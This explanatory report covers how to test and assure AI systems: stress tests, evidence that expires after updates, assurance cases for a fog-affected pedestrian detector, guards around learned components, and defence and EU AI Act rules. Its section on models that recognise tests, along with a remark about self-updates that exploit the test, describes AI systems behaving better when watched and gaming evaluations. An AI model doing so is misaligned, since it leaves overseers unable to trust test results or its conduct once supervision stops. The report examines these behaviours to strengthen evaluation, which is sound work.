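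Littlewood and Strigini doubted that stress tests could measure reliability. They thought the tests were mainly useful for finding bugs, because software usually fails on particular combinations of events rather than from excessive load. This objection is weaker for perception systems, whose performance often does decline steadily as fog or noise increases. It applies well to AI agents, which can cope with a server failure and then misread an ordinary sentence. A stress test that finds failures in an agent is informative, but it is hard to estimate a failure rate for normal use from a test that finds none.

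### When an update makes evidence expire

A test result applies only to the version tested. Pan, Hong and Xie argue that evidence about an AI system expires when its model, its tools or the documents it searches change. They recommend recording every change, including changes to instructions and workflows, and retesting whatever it affects. Even a repair can make a system worse. Littlewood and Strigini note that the harm from a bad repair has no upper limit, and that only a long period of use without failures seems to justify confidence in a repair.

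The time between updates therefore limits how low a failure rate an owner can demonstrate. An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day could complete 2,995 in about seven hours. To support a claim of at most one failure in a million tasks, it would need to complete three million without a failure, which would take 300 days. If its owner updates it every 30 days, each version completes only 300,000 tasks, which can support a limit of about one failure in 100,000 if none of them fail.

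Tens of millions of miles without a death may not be enough to show that an autonomous vehicle is as safe as a human driver. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026, across three software versions and an estimated 116 million miles. If each version had driven a third of that distance without a death, each version's record would show only that its death rate was below about 7.7 per 100 million miles, which is seven times the national rate for human drivers.

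Waymo pools the miles driven by its different versions because separating them would make the comparison less precise. It evaluates each new version before release with several other methods, then uses the road data to check that this evaluation works. The pooled record is therefore good evidence that Waymo's approvals have been sound so far, but weaker evidence about the version now on the road.

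Discarding all earlier test results after every update would be too strict. If an engineer changes the wording of an agent's greeting, most of the test results for refunds probably still hold. But someone has to argue that the change doesn't affect other behaviour, and this is difficult after retraining, which can alter a neural network's behaviour on any input.

Systems that update themselves make the problem harder, because the version under test may soon change. Pan, Hong and Xie would treat each lasting self-update as a repair, giving it a version number, having someone independent test it, and comparing failure rates before and after. They would also require a person to confirm any consequential change. They warn that a higher score after a self-update may come from exploiting the test rather than from real improvement.

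### Models that recognise tests

A model that can detect a test may behave differently during it than in real use. In 2025 and 2026, AI laboratories and independent institutes found that advanced language models could often distinguish tests from real use better than chance, and that some mentioned the possibility of a test in their written reasoning. In several experiments, models behaved better when they identified the situation as a test, although the effect varied between models and tasks.

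If a model can recognise tests, testers can't assume that trials resemble real use, even if the tasks are typical. Suppose a model recognises 80% of 2,995 trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 599 provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, so if the model doesn't fail in any trial, testers can set an upper limit of 0.5% on its failure rate, instead of 0.1%. If it recognises every trial, they can't set a limit from the results.

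Evaluators usually cannot tell which trials the model recognised as tests, so they don't know which ones to discard. A model may recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning, just as models often use a hint without mentioning it. The trials it doesn't recognise might also be the most ordinary ones, which would leave dangerous situations untested. Stress tests are especially easy to recognise, because a scenario that combines a rare opportunity for harm with a convenient lack of supervision looks contrived.

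Evaluators can make tests more realistic by building them from records of real use, and can check whether a model's behaviour changes when they add or remove signs of a test. A change would show that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Finding no change is weaker evidence, since the model may have relied on a sign that the evaluator did not notice. Monitoring a model in actual use avoids the difference between test and use, but any failures have real consequences. Owners can limit these by starting with tasks where a person confirms each action, as Pan, Hong and Xie recommend. However, the model might behave well only because a person is checking, so its record under supervision may not predict how it behaves once the checks stop.

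## Assurance cases and the confidence they justify

Even after long testing, someone has to reason from the results to decide whether to use the system. A detector's miss rate in simulated fog matters on real streets only if the simulation is realistic, the vehicle responds well to what the detector reports, and nobody has overlooked another danger. In an assurance case, engineers write this reasoning down so that other people can check and challenge it.

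### Claims, arguments and evidence

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such cases on behalf of Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory. A claim states a property of the system or one of its parts. Evidence is a fact, such as a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A claim like "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so engineers develop it into subclaims until they can attach evidence to each one. The templates allow five kinds of step:

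| Step | What engineers do | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Give a vague term a precise meaning | "Acceptable" becomes a maximum miss rate |
| Decomposition | Split a claim into parts | Light fog and dense fog get separate subclaims |
| Substitution | Replace a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing | Simulated fog stands in for real fog |
| Calculation or proof | Work out a value | Speed and braking rate give the stopping distance |
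| Evidence incorporation | Attach evidence to a claim | A test report supports the miss rate |

Every step also needs a side claim that explains why the step is valid. For the substitution, the side claim is that the detector behaves in simulated fog as it does in real fog. Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side claims out of their diagrams to save space, but say that a real case must state and justify them.

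### A case for a detector in fog

Detector A, one of the four imagined pedestrian detectors, misses 2% of pedestrians in clear air, 6% in light fog (100 metres' visibility) and 20% in dense fog (50 metres). Suppose its owner claims that it degrades acceptably in fog when fitted to a delivery vehicle. The vehicle may drive slowly until visibility falls to 100 metres. Below that it has to find somewhere to park, and it still needs the detector while it looks.

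The owner's engineers test the detector in simulated fog. All the figures are invented.

| Subclaim | Measurement | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector finds nearly all pedestrians in light fog | Share of 3,000 pedestrians missed in single images at 100 metres | 6% | 7% |
| It still finds most of them in dense fog | The same at 50 metres | 20% | 25% |
| It has no sudden drop in between | Largest rise in the miss rate for each 10 metres of lost visibility | 4 points | 5 points |
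| Engineers can foresee its miss rate | Largest gap between forecast and actual rates on 20 new streets | 2 points | 3 points |
| The vehicle notices dense fog and parks | Failures in 299 staged trials | 0 | 1% |

The argument has to include the reasons these five subclaims are enough. The subclaim about sudden drops, for example, covers errors in the vehicle's visibility sensor. If the sensor reads 10 metres too high, the detector's miss rate is at most 5 percentage points higher than it would be at the measured visibility. Detector C's performance collapses at 80 metres, so the same sensor error could mean a miss rate of 90% instead of 2%. The forecasts matter because the owner has to decide where the vehicle may operate before it has driven there in fog.

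### A defeater and its answer

A defeater is a reason why a claim or an argument might fail. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a test in which the detector missed 15% of children in light fog. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the claim without showing that it is false.

The fog case is open to an undercutting defeater because all the images came from a simulator. Agnihotri and colleagues found only a weak correlation between models' scores in artificial fog and in real fog, so the side claim that the two are equivalent needs its own support.

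To answer the defeater, the engineers photograph 600 different pedestrians in natural fog at a visibility of 100 metres. The detector misses 42 of them, or 7%. With so few images, the true rate could be as high as 8.7% at the usual 95% confidence, so the evidence does not support the limit of 7%. Instead of collecting more images, the engineers raise the limit to 9% and make the vehicle drive more slowly.

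The engineers then have to argue that the lower speed makes up for the extra misses. Suppose the detector can first make out a person at 60 metres, and the vehicle reacts in one second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. At 10 metres a second it needs about 27 metres to stop, which leaves the detector 3.3 seconds to find the person. At 8 metres a second the detector has 5.2 seconds, and so more images. But the extra images help only if the detector doesn't keep missing the same person. It might miss someone in a grey coat in every image, so the engineers need another subclaim, supported by measuring detection of each pedestrian over a whole approach.

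The case now has a different limit, a lower speed and a new subclaim. Bloomfield and colleagues expect a case to grow like this as engineers deal with defeaters. They also suggest building a counter-case, an argument meant to refute the claim, to find doubts that the original team has missed.

### Defences around an opaque component

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that engineers should trust learned components as little as possible. Engineers understand how conventional software works, so they can check that the specification meets the requirements, that the program meets the specification, and that nothing else in the program does harm. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no strong method guarantees that a network that works on its training examples will also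 work on similar ones. Testing cannot make up for this lack of understanding when failures must be extremely rare.

Their alternative is to surround the learned component with guards, simpler components that check the system's behaviour as it runs and intervene when necessary. Guards are well suited to a drone that has to stay inside a set area. A conventional navigation system can detect that the drone is leaving and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, so the guarantee holds however badly the learned controller behaves. Designers can also change the task to make a guard possible, for example by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track.

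Pedestrian detection is much harder to guard, because a guard that checks whether the road is clear has to perceive pedestrians too. A simple emergency brake can use conventional software, but it covers only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories, and tests in which current emergency brakes did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. They describe designers as torn between crude guards they can assure and more effective ones that depend on machine learning.

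A fatal accident in Arizona in 2018 shows why they are wary of evidence about perception. An Uber test car's sensors first registered a woman walking a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", and then switched repeatedly between the two. Later it classified her as a bicycle, then as "unknown", then as a bicycle again, and it never correctly predicted her path. A test that counts misses in single images, like the one in the fog case, would have counted many of the images of her as successes.

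### Evidence from requirements, data and training

Researchers at the University of York take the other position, that engineers can assure a learned component itself if they gather evidence at every stage of its development. Their method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), has six stages. Applied to the detector, they would look like this:

1. **Scope.** Describe the detector's role in the vehicle and the conditions it will work in, including fog.
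2. **Requirements.** Turn the danger of hitting someone into requirements for the detector, such as a maximum miss rate at each visibility.
3. **Data.** Show that the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, for example that they include children and people in dark clothes at every fog density.
4. **Training.** Justify the choice of network and training settings.
5. **Verification.** Test the detector against the requirements, using images that its developers have not used.
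6. **Deployment.** Show that it still meets the requirements once it is installed in the vehicle.

The best argument for this approach is that a guard may need information, such as where people are, that only a learned component can provide. Someone then has to justify relying on that component. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this argument and say that both perspectives are needed. They describe a spectrum between the two positions, along which an assurance case relies more or less on the learned parts.

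Evidence about training data can also explain a test result, which makes it easier to judge where the result will hold. In the FogDrive study, for example, a detector did badly in fog mainly because it had trained only on clear scenes. If an assessor knows that detector A's training images include no fog with visibility below 100 metres, they have good reason to doubt the detector at 50 metres, even before seeing a test.

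### How each position handles the fog

In the fog case, guards such as a visibility sensor and a conventional speed limiter could make the vehicle slow down and park regardless of what the detector reports. Engineers can analyse both components fully, which can support this subclaim much more strongly than 299 trials could. But the vehicle still has to detect pedestrians while it looks for a parking space in dense fog, and the limiter cannot do that.

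A radar-based emergency brake would help with this, because fog affects radar much less than it affects a camera. Suppose the vehicle may fail to stop for at most one in 10,000 people in its path, and the detector misses one in 100 over a whole approach. If the assurance case gives the detector no credit, the brake alone has to meet the one-in-10,000 limit, which would take about 30,000 trials without a failure to demonstrate. If the case gives the detector full credit and the two fail independently, the brake may fail for at most one person in 100, which takes 299 such trials to demonstrate.

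Those 299 trials are enough only if the brake works as well for people the detector misses as for everyone else. To check that directly, engineers would have to test the brake on 299 people the detector had missed, which would take about 30,000 encounters at one miss in 100. Giving the detector credit therefore saves no testing unless engineers can justify assuming that the detector and brake fail independently, or can stage the difficult encounters.

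York's method supports the parts of the case that guards do not cover, but it justifies only modest confidence in them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, as a rough guide, that "weak" assurance corresponds to about one failure in a thousand and "strong" assurance to one in a billion. Well-chosen training images and independent tests could plausibly support the miss rates in the fog case, but they could not show that the detector almost never fails. They also provide little evidence about its performance in kinds of fog that nobody thought to include, such as fog lit by the vehicle's own headlamps.

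For this vehicle, it makes sense to rely on guards for the decision to slow down and park, and on York's kind of evidence for what the detector can see in the meantime. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British-based network of safety engineers, combines the two approaches in its objectives for autonomous systems. Some aim to prevent faults in the learned computation, and others to tolerate them in the surrounding system. One of these requires the system to tolerate inputs inconsistent with its training inputs. The club says that projects have applied the objectives, but that the objectives are not yet "proven through use".

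### Putting a number on an argument

A miss rate describes the detector, whereas confidence in an assurance case concerns whether the reasoning is right. Many researchers have tried to calculate this confidence from the parts of the argument. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the fog case's five subclaims, and the top claim needs all of them. If the doubts are independent, the confidence in the top claim is $0.95^5$, or 77%. If the assessor knows nothing about how the doubts are related, the safe rule is to add them up:

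$$P(\text{all true})\ge 1-\sum_{i}(1-p_i)$$

This gives at least 75% confidence. But the result depends on how finely the engineers divide the argument. If they split the same case into 20 subclaims and the assessor is 95% confident in each, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero, even though the more detailed case may be easier to check.

Other formulas fail in the opposite direction. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the engineers have dealt with each of 99 hazards, but knows that they have ignored the hundredth. If the formula averages the confidence over all 100, the result is 98%, which looks reassuring even if the ignored hazard is the one that kills people.

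In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA tested twelve published methods for this kind of calculation. Proponents had usually supported a method with a worked example in which it gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway altered such examples and found that every method could give implausible results. They concluded that the methods needed further validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. Their result shows that one plausible example is very weak evidence for a method, though it doesn't prove that a reliable method is impossible.

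Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 puts the logic of the argument before the numbers. An argument should be indefeasible, meaning that engineers have searched for defeaters (reasons it might be wrong) so thoroughly that no credible new information would overturn it. It should also rest on established theories, and critics should challenge it. Requiring indefeasibility avoids the problem with the average, because an ignored hazard breaks the argument no matter how strong the rest is. However, people still have to judge when they have searched enough, and a team that never thinks of headlamps in fog could sincerely call its case indefeasible.

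Once an argument has passed this examination, Bloomfield and Rushby do allow confidence in it to be expressed as a number. They treat engineers' 95% confidence in the argument as a 95% probability that the system has no faults. They then say that after $n$ hours without a failure, another $10n$ are likely to be free of failures too. The conservative Bayesian reasoning used for clean trials gives this a probability of at least 96%, even under the worst assumption about the remaining 5%. Someone with no prior opinion would put it at only 9%.

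Almost all of that 96% comes from the prior belief. The calculation could therefore suit the speed limiter, a short program, but not the detector, which has known faults.

Bloomfield and Rushby also use the calculation to argue that evidence for a system's safety can be gathered in stages over its life. An aircraft system may need to run for a billion hours across a whole fleet, but only for about 100,000 in its first year, when few copies are flying. By the tenfold rule, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to begin, and each year without failures then supports operation for the next. They acknowledge that early users bear more risk than later ones, but find this acceptable because the estimated risk is tolerable from the start. Koopman, the self-driving safety expert, has criticised versions of the idea that rely only on tests and accumulating experience but, according to Bloomfield and Rushby,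 accepts it when there is justified confidence beforehand.

Evidence from use can also show that an argument is failing. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety performance indicators, which track lesser claims in the case. The critical claim might be that a car does not hit pedestrians, and a lesser one that it stays at least a metre away from them. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty. If the whole fleet does, part of the argument is probably wrong, and engineers can find this out before anyone is hurt.

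For most cases, confidence remains a matter of judgement. Bloomfield and colleagues say that calculating it is "very much a research topic". In many situations, they expect assessors to deal with defeaters until none is a significant source of doubt, and then to describe their confidence in words such as "adequate".

### Guidance for testing US military systems

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends assurance cases and lists calculating confidence as one of their difficulties. It recommends both York's AMLAS and runtime checks on the system's behaviour, without choosing between the two positions.

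Like Tate, the guidebook separates trust from trustworthiness, which testers can measure more objectively. It calls for testers to find out when a system performs effectively, when it does not, and when its performance is uncertain. A tester who did this well would give operators much of what they need to predict failures. It also calls for systems to report problems they cannot handle.

Two of its test methods are directly relevant to degradation. In boundary testing, software searches a simulation for conditions in which the system's output changes rapidly, and testers then check those conditions in the real world. This is a good way to find a collapse like detector C's at 80 metres. In failure path testing, testers deliberately cause faults such as invalid inputs and lost connections, and check that the system recovers, falls back or degrades gracefully.

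Neither method sets a passing score. The guidebook argues more generally that policy should specify outcomes and processes instead of particular metrics, because metrics soon become outdated as technology changes and developers start to aim at them. The guidebook is only guidance, whereas Directive 3000.09 is binding but covers only weapons. The directive requires realistic testing that includes an analysis of unanticipated behaviour, and evidence that any AI is robust "according to design requirements". How much degradation is acceptable therefore depends on each programme's requirements.

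### European defence definitions

For the European Defence Agency, the TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) lists more than 40 properties, with a definition and, where possible, a way to measure each. These five are the most relevant:

| Property | Definition, shortened | Suggested measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Keeps its intended level of performance under any circumstances | Delays, errors and deviations, with injected errors and simulated attacks |
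| Reliability | Gives consistently correct results in operation | Performance on familiar and slightly varied data, recognition of unfamiliar data, calibration, resistance to altered inputs |
| Resilience | Recovers quickly after an incident | Mean time to recovery |
| Transparency | Its makers communicate appropriate information about it | Documentation, explanations, data sources, interpretability, analysis of bias |
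| Predictability | People can make reliable assumptions about its output | None |

The definition of robustness is too strict for measuring degradation. All four imagined detectors get worse in fog, so all four fail it, and an evaluator could not use it to rate a gradual decline above a collapse. The entry for reliability is more practical, because comparing performance on familiar and slightly varied data gives two points on a degradation curve.

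Predictability has a definition but no measure, although evaluators could use the Brier score or count how often people forecast the system's behaviour correctly. The five factors suggested for transparency all concern disclosure or explanation rather than whether people can predict what the system will do.

### Articles 13 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as safety components in transport infrastructure, AI in robot-assisted surgery, and software that sorts job applications.

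Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lives. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. It therefore covers what happens when a system fails as well as its ordinary performance, but does not define how gradually performance must decline.

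Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the expected accuracy and robustness, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. For detector A, the table of miss rates at each visibility would be a useful way to do this, but a general warning that fog may reduce accuracy would not help an operator decide when to stop. The article does not require anyone to test whether users can predict the system's failures.

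Neither article is in force for high-risk systems yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives these dates after this year's amendment to the law:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

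Under the Act, road vehicles remain mainly subject to the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules, so Articles 13 and 15 would not apply directly to the delivery vehicle's detector. However, the EU must take the same requirements into account when it writes new approval rules for AI in vehicles.

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general terms into specific tests, and a system that conforms to them is presumed to comply with the matching requirements. The European Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. A company preparing for December 2027 therefore knows that its system must be robust and transparent but has no harmonised standard for measuring either property.
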